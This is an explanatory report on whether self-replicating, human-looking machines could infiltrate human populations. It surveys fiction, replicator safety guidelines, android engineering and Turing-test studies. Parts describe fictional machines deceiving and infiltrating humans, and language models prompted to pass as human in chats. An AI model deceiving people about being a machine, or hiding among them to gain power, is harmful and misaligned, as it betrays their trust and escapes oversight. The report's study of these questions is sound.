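# Could self-replicating machines pass as humans and infiltrate human populations?

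## The scenario, its origins and the claims it makes

The infiltration scenario is a speculative catastrophe in which machines that look and act like people copy themselves and live unnoticed among humans until they are numerous or well placed enough to do great harm. The idea comes from science fiction. Scientists and engineers have worried about machines multiplying out of control since at least the early 1970s, but the machines they had in mind did not look human. As of late 2026, no machine fits the description, although laboratories and companies are working on several of the required abilities.

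### Four claims in one story

Told as a story, the scenario sounds like a single idea. It makes four separate claims:

1. A machine can pass as human. Passing means that people whom nobody has told otherwise take the machine for a human, at a stated distance and for a stated time. Fooling a driver who goes by at thirty metres and fooling a dinner guest for three hours both count, and they have little in common.
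2. A machine can self-replicate. That is, a machine or a system of machines can make a working copy of itself, and the copy can make further copies.
3. One system can do both of these things.
4. The copies can live undetected in a population. The short word for this is infiltration: passing continuously while holding a place in a society, with an identity, relationships and routine contact with institutions such as banks and hospitals.

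The list is partly redundant, since a system that both passes as human and replicates itself also satisfies the separate claims about passing and replicating. Keeping the claims apart is still useful because the evidence for them comes from different sources. A lifelike robot face at a trade fair is evidence about passing, while a robot arm that assembles a second arm is evidence about self-replication. Neither shows whether a machine could manufacture the face, or whether a robot with that face could hold down a job for ten years.

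All four claims have to be true together, so their probabilities multiply. Write A for passing, B for self-replication, C for both in one system and D for living undetected, and read the bar as "given that":

P(all four) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C)

Suppose someone gives claim A a 95% chance of being true, B a 95% chance if A is true, C a 5% chance if A and B are true, and D a 50% chance if the other three are true. The chance that all four are true is then about 2%. These figures are invented, but they show how a person could be nearly certain of half the claims and still be right to doubt the scenario as a whole. A person who doubts any one of the claims, however, can't consistently be confident in the scenario, so a good argument against one claim is also an argument against the scenario.

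### The scenario in fiction

The oldest work behind the idea is Karel Čapek's 1920 Czech play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which brought the word "robot" into English. In the English version (1923), an island factory makes workers from an artificial living substance by the hundred thousand and sells them openly. A visitor, Helena Glory, chats with the manager's typist and refuses to believe that the typist is a Robot. Soon afterwards, she mistakes the factory's human managers for Robots and promises to help them. The play thus assumes that Robots can pass as human, but only the best grade and only for a few minutes' talk. Ordinary Robots have blank faces and move mechanically.

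After killing every human but one, the Robots have plenty of coal, spindles and labour but cannot replicate themselves, because the written formula was burned. Eight million of them die within a year, though the last scene hints that two unusual Robots may be able to reproduce sexually. The Robots also don't infiltrate human society, since they do jobs such as sweeping streets and keeping accounts where everyone knows they are Robots.

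Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953) comes much closer to the full scenario. Automatic factories deep underground build small bladed robots to fight a Soviet army. No human goes near the factories, and in time they start producing their own designs, including a wounded soldier on a crutch and a thin boy with a teddy bear. An American officer walks with the boy for an afternoon. The boy refuses food, shows no expression and looks about eight but says he is thirteen, and the officer attributes each oddity to the war. The boy is revealed as a machine only when enemy soldiers shoot him and wheels roll out. He had passed as human largely because people in a ruined world no longer expect much of a child. Two other models pass more convincingly. One serves as a soldier in the Soviet bunker, and the other looks like a young woman, whom the soldiers visit in a nearby cellar. These machines do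 infiltrate human groups, but on a small scale and in a countryside with hardly any institutions left.

In Dick's story, factories build the human-looking machines, which do not build one another. The story therefore combines passing as human and reproduction in one system only if the factories count as part of it. Even then, the factories would have to be able to build more factories to meet the definition of self-replication, and the plot does not depend on whether they can.

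Christian Duguay's film *Screamers* (1995) moves the story to a mining planet in 2078 and rests on the same assumptions. It adds a test: the commander, unsure whether a woman he is travelling with is human, cuts her hand and trusts her when he sees blood, but she is a machine.

The cyborgs in *The Terminator* (1984) pass as human and infiltrate human groups, but the story doesn't require them to replicate themselves. In its back story, as EBSCO's *The Terminator (film)* summarises it, the computer defence network Skynet builds cyborgs, part machine and part living tissue, to infiltrate the last camps of human survivors. In the main plot, the machine passes only briefly. James Cameron's treatment for *The Terminator* (posted online in 2020) has Sarah Connor waiting in a bar for a police lieutenant whose voice she knows only from the telephone. When the machine sits down opposite her, she addresses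 it by the lieutenant's name, and it points a gun at her almost at once. Earlier, alone in a car, it eats a chocolate bar with the wrapper on, a mistake that would have exposed it in company.

The fullest version of the scenario is in the remade television series *Battlestar Galactica* (2004–2009) and the 2003 miniseries before it. The Cylons, robots that once rebelled against their human makers, now include twelve human-looking models, most of them in many copies. One Cylon becomes the lover of a famous scientist, uses him to get into the military's defence computers and plants the malware that leaves twelve planets open to nuclear attack. Another is a fighter pilot who believes that she is human. Others work as a priest, a reporter and a doctor. All four claims hold in the series if the replicating system is Cylon society as a whole. But the infiltrators' bodies are made of biological material,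 so it is doubtful whether they count as machines.

In both Dick's story and the series, people discover infiltrators by seeing identical copies. Photographs in the story show three identical boys with three identical bears, and in the series the Cylon priest is exposed when his double arrives with a party of refugees. This is a difficulty for the scenario, because a machine that copies itself exactly also copies its face. To stay hidden, the system would have to make every copy look different, which requires more than replication alone.

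### Replicators without disguise

Outside fiction, the worry has been only about reproduction. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, Freitas and Merkle (2004) name the physicist Freeman Dyson as perhaps one of the earliest scientists to voice it, in a 1972 lecture. Dyson imagined a single "egg machine" that, with the right program, would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities and power stations, launch spaceships or raise chickens. He was mostly hopeful, expecting humans to keep control of the programs and thinking the technology could end economic scarcity for rich and poor nations alike, but he warned that if used unwisely it offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster".

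Machines need not be hostile to cause that disaster. Freitas and Merkle point to another story by Dick, "Autofac" (1955), in which a network of automatic factories keeps consuming the planet's minerals after a war because the survivors have no way to tell it that the war is over. In the extreme form of the fear, called "gray goo", microscopic machines turn whatever matter surrounds them into more of themselves until little else remains.

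The concern led to guidelines, which the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, completed in 2000. Freitas and Merkle, who helped to draft them, trace the first discussion of safeguards for molecular-scale replicators to Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. The guidelines' central principle is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Suggested safeguards include making replicators depend on a fuel or ingredient that does not occur in nature, controlling them by broadcast signals, and building in an expiry date. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study covering self-replicating nanoscale machines, but the final law called only for a study of molecular self-assembly, a much less ambitious subject.

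None of this concerns machines that pass as human or hide among people. Gray goo would do its damage openly, by growing faster than anyone could stop it, and Dyson's industrial complex would not look human. Someone persuaded by the replicator literature has reason to take self-replication seriously, but not yet to expect androids. Freitas and Merkle also offer a mild argument against building a replicator that is also an android. They would keep replication inside a controlled factory and have it make products that cannot replicate, arguing that such products are simpler, smaller and more efficient than devices that must do their job and also copy themselves. They have medical devices in mind, but the same reasoning should apply to an artificial person.

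### Three distinctions and some terms

A humanoid robot has a head, two arms and usually two legs, whether or not anyone could mistake it for a person. An android is a humanoid robot designed to look like a real person, with skin, hair and facial movement, though it may well fail to pass as one. The Cylon foot soldier, with its chrome armour and glowing red visor, is humanoid but not an android. In 2005 Hanson Robotics built an android portrait of Philip K. Dick that answered visitors' questions, but it was exhibited as a robot and so never had to pass as human.

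Unlike mass production, self-replication produces something that can itself replicate. A car plant makes cars, but neither the cars nor the plant can make another car plant. Čapek's factory is also a mass producer, even though Robots do the manual work. Robots assembling robots on a line that people designed and supplied is still mass production.

Self-replicating machines can eventually outnumber factory-built ones, but they may take many years to catch up. If a factory builds 50,000 androids a year and a single replicator's population doubles every year, then after ten years the factory has built 500,000 androids and there are 1,024 replicators. The totals are about equal after twenty years, at roughly a million each. In the following year, the replicators add another million and the factory adds another 50,000. A hostile system that needed many androids quickly might therefore do better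 to take over a factory.

*More Recent Developments*, a survey of work on self-replicators since the 1960s, distinguishes standard-replicators, which only copy themselves, from maker-replicators, which can also make other things. The scenario could involve either kind. An android that builds androids would be a standard-replicator, whereas a factory that builds both factories and androids would be a maker-replicator, and its androids would not need to be able to copy themselves.

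Copying software is much easier than copying a body. The Internet worm that Robert Morris released in November 1988 spread by itself and caused widespread damage. In Tierra, a system that the ecologist Tom Ray built in the early 1990s, small programs competed for memory and processor time in which to copy themselves, and some evolved into parasites that used their neighbours' copying code. These programs are real self-replicators, as *More Recent Developments* treats them, but they ran on computers that people had already built. An AI system that could copy itself onto a thousand servers would still have no bodies, because a body needs metal, motors, skin and a power supply, and something has to make or fetch each of them. In *Battlestar Galactica*, likewise, a dead Cylon's mind can transfer to a new body only if a ship with a spare one is in range.

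It is therefore always fair to ask how much a replicator gets from its surroundings. The German engineer Konrad Zuse, who worked on a self-reproducing assembly machine from around 1970 until he gave it up in 1974, used the word *Rahmen*, or frame, for everything the environment has to supply, from raw materials and energy to prefabricated parts and instructions. The more elaborate the frame, the less the machine does for itself. The usual measure of a replicator's self-sufficiency is closure, the share of its parts, energy and instructions that it can supply itself. A part that it cannot make, such as a microchip, and must get from outside is called a vitamin part. Many experimental replicators consist of modules, standard robotic units that join together to form a larger machine.

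In this report, "machine" means a manufactured device. Engineered living tissue is a boundary case, since cells already reproduce and a body grown from them would raise different questions. Čapek's Robots and the human-looking Cylons are both boundary cases of this kind, so neither is much of a guide to what a machine built from motors and silicone could do.

The remaining terms concern robot bodies. A degree of freedom is one independent way a body can move. A hinge has one, and a lifelike face needs many. Resolution is how finely a machine's shape or surface can be controlled. A figure made of fist-sized blocks has too little resolution to form an eyelid. Teleoperation is a person's remote control of a robot, which can make the robot seem far more capable than it is on its own. The uncanny valley is a proposed drop in people's comfort when a figure looks almost human.

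## Building a body that looks and moves like a person's

A machine needs a convincing body to pass as human at close range. One early android nearly had one, because most of its machinery was kept outside it. At the 2005 World Exposition in Aichi, Japan, the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University exhibited Repliee Q1expo, a seated copy of the television newscaster Ayako Fujii. Scientific American's *Android Science* reports that Ishiguro and the robot maker Kokoro copied Fujii with silicone rubber and plaster moulds, then covered a metal skeleton with polyurethane and a five-millimetre skin of soft, tinted silicone. With a wig, lipstick and clothes, the android could pass as human for a few seconds from several metres away.

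An earlier android, cast from Ishiguro's four-year-old daughter, had only a few actuators (the devices that move a robot's parts), and its movements were jerky. Repliee had 42 small, quiet actuators that moved its upper body smoothly. They ran on air from a compressor the size of a fridge, which could not fit inside a human-sized body, so Repliee could not walk. Most of its controls and sensors were also outside its body. Sensors in the floor tracked visitors, while cameras and microphones picked up faces, gestures and speech.

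Since then, engineers have fitted batteries, motors, cameras and computers into human-sized bodies. But the parts interfere with one another. Skin and clothing trap heat and press on the mechanism, batteries add weight, and motors and fans make noise. As of late 2026, the robots with the most humanlike faces walk badly, if at all, and worse than robots without human faces.

### Skin

Silicone is still the usual material for artificial skin, since it stretches, takes colour and picks up fine detail from a mould. In June 2026 the Chinese company UBTech launched the U1, a line of companion androids. Their silicone skin imitates pores and blood vessels, according to The Standard's *Humanoid AI companions disappoint buyers with limited capabilities*. HK01's *全球首款全尺寸超仿生機械人售價¥17萬 主打情感陪伴模樣可定製* (2026) reports, citing staff at a trade fair, that buyers can pay extra for a face of their choice if the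 person portrayed agrees. Custom faces would avoid the identical copies that gave the infiltrators away in *Second Variety* and *Battlestar Galactica*.

Silicone is less convincing in motion and to the touch. It doesn't heal, sweat or blush, and it doesn't slide over fat and muscle as real skin does. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots* that elastic skin also pulls back on the motors underneath, making some movements difficult or impossible. Not every maker gets the surface right, either. Fox News called the skin of Moya, an android from the Shanghai company DroidUp, "plasticky".

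Living skin might do better in the long run. In June 2024, a team led by Shoji Takeuchi at the University of Tokyo published a method in *Cell Reports Physical Science* for attaching it to a robot's face. Soft, wet tissue is difficult to keep in place on a hard, moving surface. Earlier methods used small hooks or anchors that stuck out of the surface, but these suited only some shapes and could damage the skin when the robot moved.

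The new anchors copy the ligaments that tie human skin to the tissue beneath it. The team made tiny V-shaped holes in the robot's surface and filled them with collagen gel, according to the University of Tokyo's *Robots face the future* (2024). The gel is too thick to flow into such small holes unaided, so the researchers first treated the surface with plasma, a common way of making plastics easier to stick to. The gel then spread into the holes while holding the skin close to the surface. It also contained living human fibroblasts, the cells that make connective tissue (Michigan Public, 2024). The anchors let the skin move with the face without tearing or peeling.

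The team covered a three-dimensional head and a flatter face with living skin. When a mechanism pulled the flatter face into a smile, the skin stretched and then returned to its original shape. Nobody would have mistaken this face for a person's, though. Smithsonian magazine's *Researchers Make a Smiling Robotic Face From Living Skin* (2024) shows it as a pink, slimy object on a dish.

Takeuchi says the skin needs surface wrinkles and a thicker outer layer, and that it lacks sweat glands, oil glands, pores, blood vessels, fat and nerves. The lack of blood vessels is probably the most serious problem, because a thick layer of cells needs them for a steady supply of food and oxygen. The tissue also dies if bacteria get in, which is a severe limit for a machine that would have to touch people and surfaces in public. Its great advantage over silicone is that it can repair small cuts, but good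 silicone still looked much more like human skin.

### The face and eyes

The human face has about forty muscles that pull on the skin from inside. Some robot heads have used compressed air to do this. Others have used motors connected to the inside of the skin by cables or rigid rods. Cables can go around corners, so the motors can sit wherever there is room, but cables can only pull. Rods can also push, but the motor has to be close to the part it moves.

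*Morpheus* (2025) describes a robot face with 33 actuators, some working through cables and others through rigid parts. The robot head in *Realistic Lip Motion Generation Based on 3D Dynamic Viseme and Coarticulation Modeling* (2026) has 29 degrees of freedom, 14 of them for the mouth. *ROSE* (November 2026) presents a compact head with 34 actuators that pull on flexible tendons.

Robot faces now have close to the same number of moving parts as human faces. This count overstates the similarity, because a muscle pulls a whole area of skin along its length, while an actuator pushes or pulls at one point. The actuators also need to be controlled well, because a face that moves out of time with the voice looks wrong however many motors it has.

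Speech is the hardest test, and the mouth that Hu and colleagues built at Columbia University shows how far the work has got. Its silicone lips have 10 degrees of freedom, and the whole face has 26 motors, according to the university's announcement as reprinted in ISPR's *Columbia U. engineers build a robot that learns to lip sync* (2026). Small magnets join the skin to rods that can push as well as pull, so the lips can pout for a "w" and close tightly for a "b". Nobody programmed a mouth shape for each sound. The robot learned its movements in stages:

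1. It made random facial movements in front of a camera. This produced 20,000 video frames, each paired with the motor command behind it.
2. The researchers turned text into speech and used Wav2Lip, a program that makes a face in a video appear to say given words, to create videos of the robot's own face speaking. These videos showed what the mouth ought to do.
3. A neural network compressed every frame, real or synthetic, into 16 numbers describing how the face looked.
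4. For each synthetic frame, the system found the real frame with the most similar numbers and took its motor command.
5. A second network learned to turn a series of such targets into smooth movement. It received an extra penalty for failing to close the lips on "b", "p" and "m", where viewers notice mistakes easily.

The matching in step 4 is a search for the nearest neighbour. If L′ is the list of 16 numbers for the synthetic frame and Lᵢ is the list for real frame i, the system picks

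i* = arg minᵢ ‖L′ − Lᵢ‖

that is, the real frame at the smallest distance from the target.

Hu and colleagues then measured how much the robot's face differed from the synthetic video on three test sentences. The average error was between 0.012 and 0.014. Many older robots open the jaw wider when the sound gets louder, and that method's error was between 0.63 and 0.83, worse than picking movements at random. A delay of 0.033 seconds, about one frame of video, raised the error roughly fourfold. The robot did about as well in ten languages absent from its training as in English.

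These results are good, but they don't show that the mouth looked human, because the researchers measured error against a computer-made video of the same robot. In a survey, 62.5% of respondents preferred the new method to two simpler ones, which doesn't show how the robot would compare with a person. The robot's timing is also a known fault. People start shaping their lips 80 to 300 milliseconds before a sound comes out, and the researchers expect that training the robot better on this will improve its timing. They call their robots "still far from natural".

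The head also has no body, and its computer is in the base. A full android has to do all this while it listens, thinks of an answer and moves its body. *ROSE* addresses part of the problem by translating the facial movements of people, animated characters and the robot into one shared code, so that speech or text can drive the robot's face directly. Products on sale are cruder. UBTech advertises more than thirty small facial expressions for the U1, but The Standard found that buyers complained of stiff expressions and slow reactions.

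The Columbia robot and Moya both have cameras inside their eyeballs, so the direction of their gaze can match what they are looking at. Staff told Chang (2026, *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China*) that the U1 can hold eye contact during a conversation. Fox News found Moya's eyes vacant, though. A convincing eye would also need a wet surface, a pupil that widens in dim light and the small, quick movements that human eyes make all the time.

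### Walking and weight

Unlike most androids, Moya can walk. DroidUp says its walk is 92% accurate, but according to The News International's *China launches world's first biomimetic AI robot that feels human* (2026), the company has not explained how it measured this. Without a method, the figure means very little. It could refer to how closely the joint angles match a recording of a person, how many steps went to plan, or how many viewers approved. Fox News described the movement as cautious and a little stiff.

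Moya's skeleton, Walker 3, updates a system connected to a third-place finish in Beijing's robot half-marathon in April 2025. That finish is evidence of stamina and balance but not of a natural gait, because a robot can cover 21 kilometres with bent knees and short, flat steps that no pedestrian would use. DroidUp planned to launch Moya by the end of 2026 at 1.2 million yuan, or about $173,000.

The cheapest version of the U1, the Lite at 119,800 yuan, is half a body. The Pro, at 169,800 yuan, is full-sized but can't walk by itself. Only the Ultra versions can, and they cost 880,000 yuan for the female model and 990,000 for the male. The full-sized body with lifelike skin is therefore the cheaper part, and walking seems to account for much of the fivefold jump in price from the Pro to the Ultra. Free Press Journal's *This Newly Launched Humanoid Robot Doubles Up As A Personal Companion* reported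 at the launch that even a walking U1 is for flat indoor floors and can't manage stairs or uneven ground.

*Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000* (Thompson, 2026) describes four new models from the American company Realbotix as lifelike torsos without arms. The company left off the lower half of the body to make them affordable. Such a robot could look human behind a reception desk, but it couldn't hand anything to a visitor.

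Weight is a less obvious problem. The male U1 is 183 centimetres tall and weighs 42 kilograms, whereas a healthy man of that height would weigh at least 62. Thubron's *Warm skin, eye contact, and microexpressions* lists Moya at 165 centimetres and about 32 kilograms, which is even lighter for its height. Low weight reduces the load on the motors and the battery, and onlookers can't see it. But anyone who hugged the robot, helped it up or sat beside it on a soft sofa might notice.

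### Hands, touch and the redesign of IRON

IRON, a humanoid robot from the Chinese carmaker XPENG, has a person's proportions and weight, capable hands and a good walk, but it has fabric skin and no lifelike face. An earlier version moved so much like a person that presenters cut it open on stage to show that nobody was inside.

The latest version of IRON, which XPENG introduced in November 2026, is 1.70 metres tall and weighs 62 kilograms, well within the healthy range for a person of that height. It has 76 degrees of freedom, with 21 in each hand and 34 in the rest of the body. A usual count for the human hand, without the wrist, is also 21, with four for each finger and five for the thumb, but this count does not measure strength, speed or skill. IRON also has much less feeling in its skin than a person does. XPENG (2026) reports more than 1,500 touch-sensitive points, while the skin on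 the palm side of a single human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors.

To get around, IRON has four cameras, an ultrasonic sensor and nine microphones. It can climb stairs and handle slopes. Live Science's *Eerily humanlike AI-powered robot enters mass production in China* (2026) gives its top speed as about two metres per second, which is faster than most people walk. But it is not yet reliable, and it fell over in public in early 2026. An adult who fell on a level floor would attract attention, and an android that did so would have to avoid being recognised as a machine by the people who came to help.

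Until late 2026, XPENG emphasized IRON's human look. The robots came in different body shapes and in male and female versions. BGR's *Xpeng's New Iron Humanoid Robot Isn't A Toy* (2026) reports that the company's engineers said they meant the design to be provocative. XPENG dropped most of this in the November redesign. Its co-president, Brian Gu, said that a humanoid robot "doesn't require a catwalk, or a curvy body" and should fit plainly into offices, stores and lobbies.

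The reasons were partly commercial, since a plainer robot is cheaper and easier to mass-produce, and partly physical. XPENG's founder, He Xiaopeng, told BGR that dressing the robot could "block sensors, cancel out some tactile capabilities, and damage thermal management".

The commercial reason has little bearing on infiltration. A company selling robot shop assistants gains nothing if customers take them for people, but the builder of an infiltrator would accept a higher cost. The physical reasons would apply to both. An android has to wear clothes, and its cameras have to look out through its eyes. An ultrasonic sensor on its chest would work only if its shirt let the sound through. A builder could work around each of these problems, such as by putting touch sensors in the outer layer of the skin, but the android would probably still see and feel less than a plain robot made from the same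 parts.

The production version of IRON is also slightly simpler than an earlier prototype, with 76 degrees of freedom instead of 82, and 21 in each hand instead of 22.

Reports differ on whether IRON is already in mass production. XPENG representatives told Live Science in September 2026 that it was, but Tesla Mag's *XPENG repousse la production de masse de son robot IRON à 2027* (2026) points out that on 16 November the company was still promising mass production by the end of the year. Most recently, on 25 November, XPENG said mass production would begin in January 2027, and it had not yet sold any units.

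### Power

A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 8.4 million joules, or 2.3 kilowatt-hours. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that averages 97 watts, so a human body runs on roughly 100 watts. This covers everything the body does, including thinking, moving and keeping warm.

For robots, the figure that makers advertise is usually running time. When buyers complained about the U1's battery life of two to four hours, UBTech replied that this was typical of full-size humanoid robots across the industry, according to TechNode's *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four hours* (2026). Running time is not a measurement of power. To turn one into the other, we need the size of the battery:

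average power = energy in the battery ÷ running time

If the battery holds one kilowatt-hour, which would take about five kilograms of lithium-ion cells, the robot would draw 250 watts if it ran for four hours and 500 watts if it ran for two. That is two and a half to five times as much as a person uses. If the battery held half as much, the robot would draw 125 to 250 watts for the same run times, which is fairly close to human efficiency. I assumed the battery's size, so I would not put much weight on the exact ratio.

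What the robot is doing also matters. A person walking at an ordinary pace uses nearly 300 watts, which would be a good figure for a walking robot. The U1 Pro can't walk, but HK01 reports the same battery life of two to four hours for it. It uses that charge to hold a pose, move its face and talk, which a person does on about 100 watts.

The running time is a bigger problem, and it doesn't depend on any guess about the battery. A robot that lasts two to four hours would use four to eight full charges in a sixteen-hour waking day. A person eats three meals in that time and can skip all of them without collapsing.

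People have this advantage because fat stores energy so well. A kilogram of body fat holds about nine kilowatt-hours, roughly 45 times as much as a kilogram of lithium-ion cells. Muscles lose most of that energy as heat, and electric motors lose much less, but fat still delivers more than ten times as much useful work per kilogram. Eating also refuels the body quickly. A 600-kilocalorie meal eaten in twenty minutes supplies energy at about 2,000 watts and keeps a person going for seven hours.

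Adding batteries might let an android run all day and charge at night, at least if it spent the day sitting and talking. If five kilograms of cells last two to four hours, a sixteen-hour day needs 20 to 40 kilograms. Adding them to the male U1 would bring it to between 57 and 77 kilograms, roughly what a man of that height should weigh. But the batteries would take up a large part of the torso, and a robot that walked would need more energy to carry them and stronger motors, which would add more weight.

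XPENG's IRON is instead supposed to recharge itself by going to a charging cabin and plugging in when it notices its battery is low. The company aims for it to be available 24 hours a day. This makes sense in a shop that owns the cabin, but an android with a job and a social life would have to find a private socket several times a day.

### Warmth, cooling and noise

Warm skin is one of the easier traits to imitate. DroidUp keeps Moya's at 32 to 36°C, which is right for a person's face, though below the body's internal temperature of about 37°C. Warming the skin need not take extra energy, because nearly all the electricity a robot uses ends up as heat. A person at rest gives off about 100 watts of heat, so a robot drawing 250 watts has more than enough to warm its skin if it can spread the heat evenly. Blood spreads heat through a person's body, but a robot needs some other way to move it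 from the motors and computer, or one patch of skin will be hot while another stays cold.

Getting rid of the remaining heat is harder. Sweat can carry away several hundred watts from a person, even under light clothing. A silicone skin holds heat in, and a shirt and jacket hold in more. This helps explain why clothing interfered with IRON's cooling, even though IRON doesn't have a thick silicone skin. An android could push warm air out through its mouth and nose, which would look like breathing, but it would need fans and ducts in a head and neck already crowded with motors.

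Fans and gears make noise. Repliee was quiet because its actuators were small and its compressor stood outside its body. A walking android has to carry all its machinery, and the U1 has 88 motorised joints. Silicone would muffle some of the sound, and nobody would hear the rest in a busy street, but it would be much harder to hide in a quiet bedroom or during an embrace. Published noise measurements for lifelike robots are scarce, so it is hard to say how far they are from being quiet enough.

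The table gives the best machine for each trait. The entries come from different robots, and no robot has all of them.

| Trait | Human value | Best machine | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Heals, sweats, blushes and feels | UBTech's U1: silicone with imitation pores and blood vessels | Doesn't heal, sweat or blush; living skin heals but lacks blood vessels, glands and nerves |
| Facial movement | About 40 muscles | The head in *ROSE*: 34 actuators | Actuators move points, not areas of skin; expressions on commercial androids are stiff |
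| Lips in speech | Take shape 80 to 300 milliseconds before the sound | Columbia's face robot: 10 degrees of freedom in the mouth | Beats other robot methods but is "still far from natural" |
| Eyes | Wet surface, changing pupils, constant small movements | Columbia's face robot and Moya: cameras in or behind the eyes | Moya's gaze looks vacant |
| Hands | 21 degrees of freedom in the fingers and thumb | IRON: 21 | Skill, and a lifelike covering that doesn't dull touch |
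| Touch | About 17,000 receptors on the palm side of one hand | IRON: more than 1,500 points in all | At least tenfold |
| Walking | About 1.4 metres per second, on almost any ground | IRON: up to 2 metres per second, with stairs and slopes | Reliability; androids with lifelike skin walk stiffly or not at all |
| Weight | At least 62 kg for a healthy man of 183 cm | IRON: 62 kg at 170 cm | None for IRON; the male U1 is about 20 kg too light |
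| Skin temperature | About 32 to 36°C on the face | Moya: 32 to 36°C | Small, if the heat is even |
| Quietness | Almost silent at rest | Repliee: quiet actuators, with the compressor outside the body | Unmeasured for a body that carries its own motors and cooling |
| Power | About 100 watts on average | U1: perhaps 125 to 500 watts, depending on the battery | Up to about fivefold, but uncertain |
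| Endurance | A full day, even without food | Typical full-size humanoid: two to four hours | Four to eight charges per waking day |

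## Whether people take a machine for a person

A machine can pass as human without having every trait of a human body if observers don't notice what is missing. How much they notice depends on how far away they are, how long they look, which senses they can use and whether they suspect anything. Distance hides skin texture, a glance is too short to show that someone never shifts in their chair, and a telephone call hides the body altogether. People who are suspicious interpret the same evidence differently.

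Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how much suspicion matters:

odds after looking = odds before looking × likelihood ratio

An android whose face passes as human on the street could easily be detected in a laboratory, because observers there have more reason to suspect it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is to come from a machine than from a person. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a man on a bench has an oddly stiff face, and that such a face is a thousand times more likely on an android. A passer-by who thinks one stranger in a billion is an android should now put the chance at one in a million, and will sensibly assume that the man has a medical condition. A laboratory volunteer who knows that one of two seated figures is an android starts at even odds, and the same stiff face raises them to a thousand to one.

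### Three tests and their gaps

In the imitation game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a woman and a man who pretends to be her. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the players as often as before. The test did not include the pass mark that many accounts give it, which is to fool 30% of judges after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on imitating a particular person, traces that figure to a separate prediction Turing made about computers around the year 2000.

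Turing deliberately left the body out of his test because he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in "artificial flesh". The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad partly restored it in his Total Turing Test. According to *A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015), a machine must match everything people can do with language, their senses and their limbs to pass. This is much closer to what an infiltrator would need, but the test measures abilities, so a robot that doesn't look human could in principle pass it.

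Strathearn and Ma's *The Multimodal Turing Test for Realistic Humanoid Robots with Embodied Artificial Intelligence* extends the Turing Test to include appearance. A judge compares a robot with a person in four five-minute stages, first on appearance, then on movements made on command, then on voice and mouth movements, and finally on conversation. The robot gets no human help in the last stage. It passes if at least 30% of judges choose wrongly or cannot decide. That is a low bar, because judges who guessed at random would be wrong half the time.

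Several rules also make the test easier for the robot. It is allowed five to ten seconds to respond to an order, and the human competitor has to set off motor sounds when moving so that the judges can't identify the robot by its noise. In the third stage, a hidden person can supply the robot's voice. The final conversation is limited to one topic from a prepared list. These rules make sense for an engineer who wants to improve one component at a time, but an infiltrator wouldn't have their help. But the judges know that one of the two is a robot, which makes passing the test harder than passing in everyday life.

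The test hardly involves touch, although other researchers have built separate tests around a handshake. Twenty minutes is also far short of the lifetime of imitation that Strathearn and Ma describe as Harnad's standard. They accept that their own robot heads are obviously different from a living head, and they recommend comparing single features, such as a mouth, with the rest covered.

### Conversation without a body

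Machines pass for people most convincingly in text. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a chatbot at the same time and then pick the person. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that 126 students and 158 people recruited online took part. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

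The two modern models did this well only when the researchers told them to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without that persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. Bergen's explanation, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, is that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what that takes. Both models are well over a year old, so newer ones may need less instruction.

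Judges still could not reliably identify the human when they had more time. In a repeat with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute chats, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and LLaMa 56%. By contrast, an earlier experiment in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for the person. But that experiment used an older model, GPT-4, so its result can't show whether unlimited time would help judges detect a better one.

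Later tests have given mixed results. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges ended 36 games with 17 right answers, 16 wrong ones and 3 undecided, which is no better than chance. The paper had expected Finnish language and culture to be difficult for the model. In the group discussions of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people told machines from humans with 72% accuracy. The machines wrote messages more than three times as long as people's, but better instructions might correct this.

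Machines do much worse when they have to speak aloud, as an android would. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking with nine voice systems, mostly for 20 to 60 seconds, and asked 397 listeners whether the second speaker was human. Listeners judged the machines to be human in 7% to 31% of cases, depending on the system. They judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

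The systems had several advantages. The researchers evened out the pauses, threw away recordings in which a system admitted to being a machine, and removed many human conversations in which people interrupted each other. The systems' replies made good sense, but their regular rhythm, misplaced stress, and lack of "um"s and audible breaths gave them away. Listeners who knew AI well were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who knew it least, so passing may get harder as people grow used to artificial voices. But voice systems have had more than a year to improve since the data ended in September 2025.

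### Looking at an android

Hiroshi Ishiguro, who built the android copy of a newscaster, tested it on people who were not looking for a robot. A curtain opened for two seconds to show the seated android and a cloth, and volunteers had to name the cloth's colour. Scientific American reports that 70% of them realised they had seen a robot when the android kept still, but only 30% did when it made the tiny movements that people make without thinking.

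Movement therefore made a large difference, but 30% is still a high rate of detection for two seconds spent looking at something else. As a rough illustration, suppose that every further two seconds gave those still fooled another 30% chance of noticing. The share still fooled after t seconds would be

0.7^(t/2)

or about 17% after ten seconds and 0.5% after thirty. Real glances are not independent like this. Someone who misses the android at first may go on missing it, while a longer look can reveal faults that a glance can't, such as a gesture that repeats. The calculation fits Ishiguro's own judgement, though. He thought that two or ten seconds of confusion was possible, "but a whole day is not", and was sure that androids would never pass for human.

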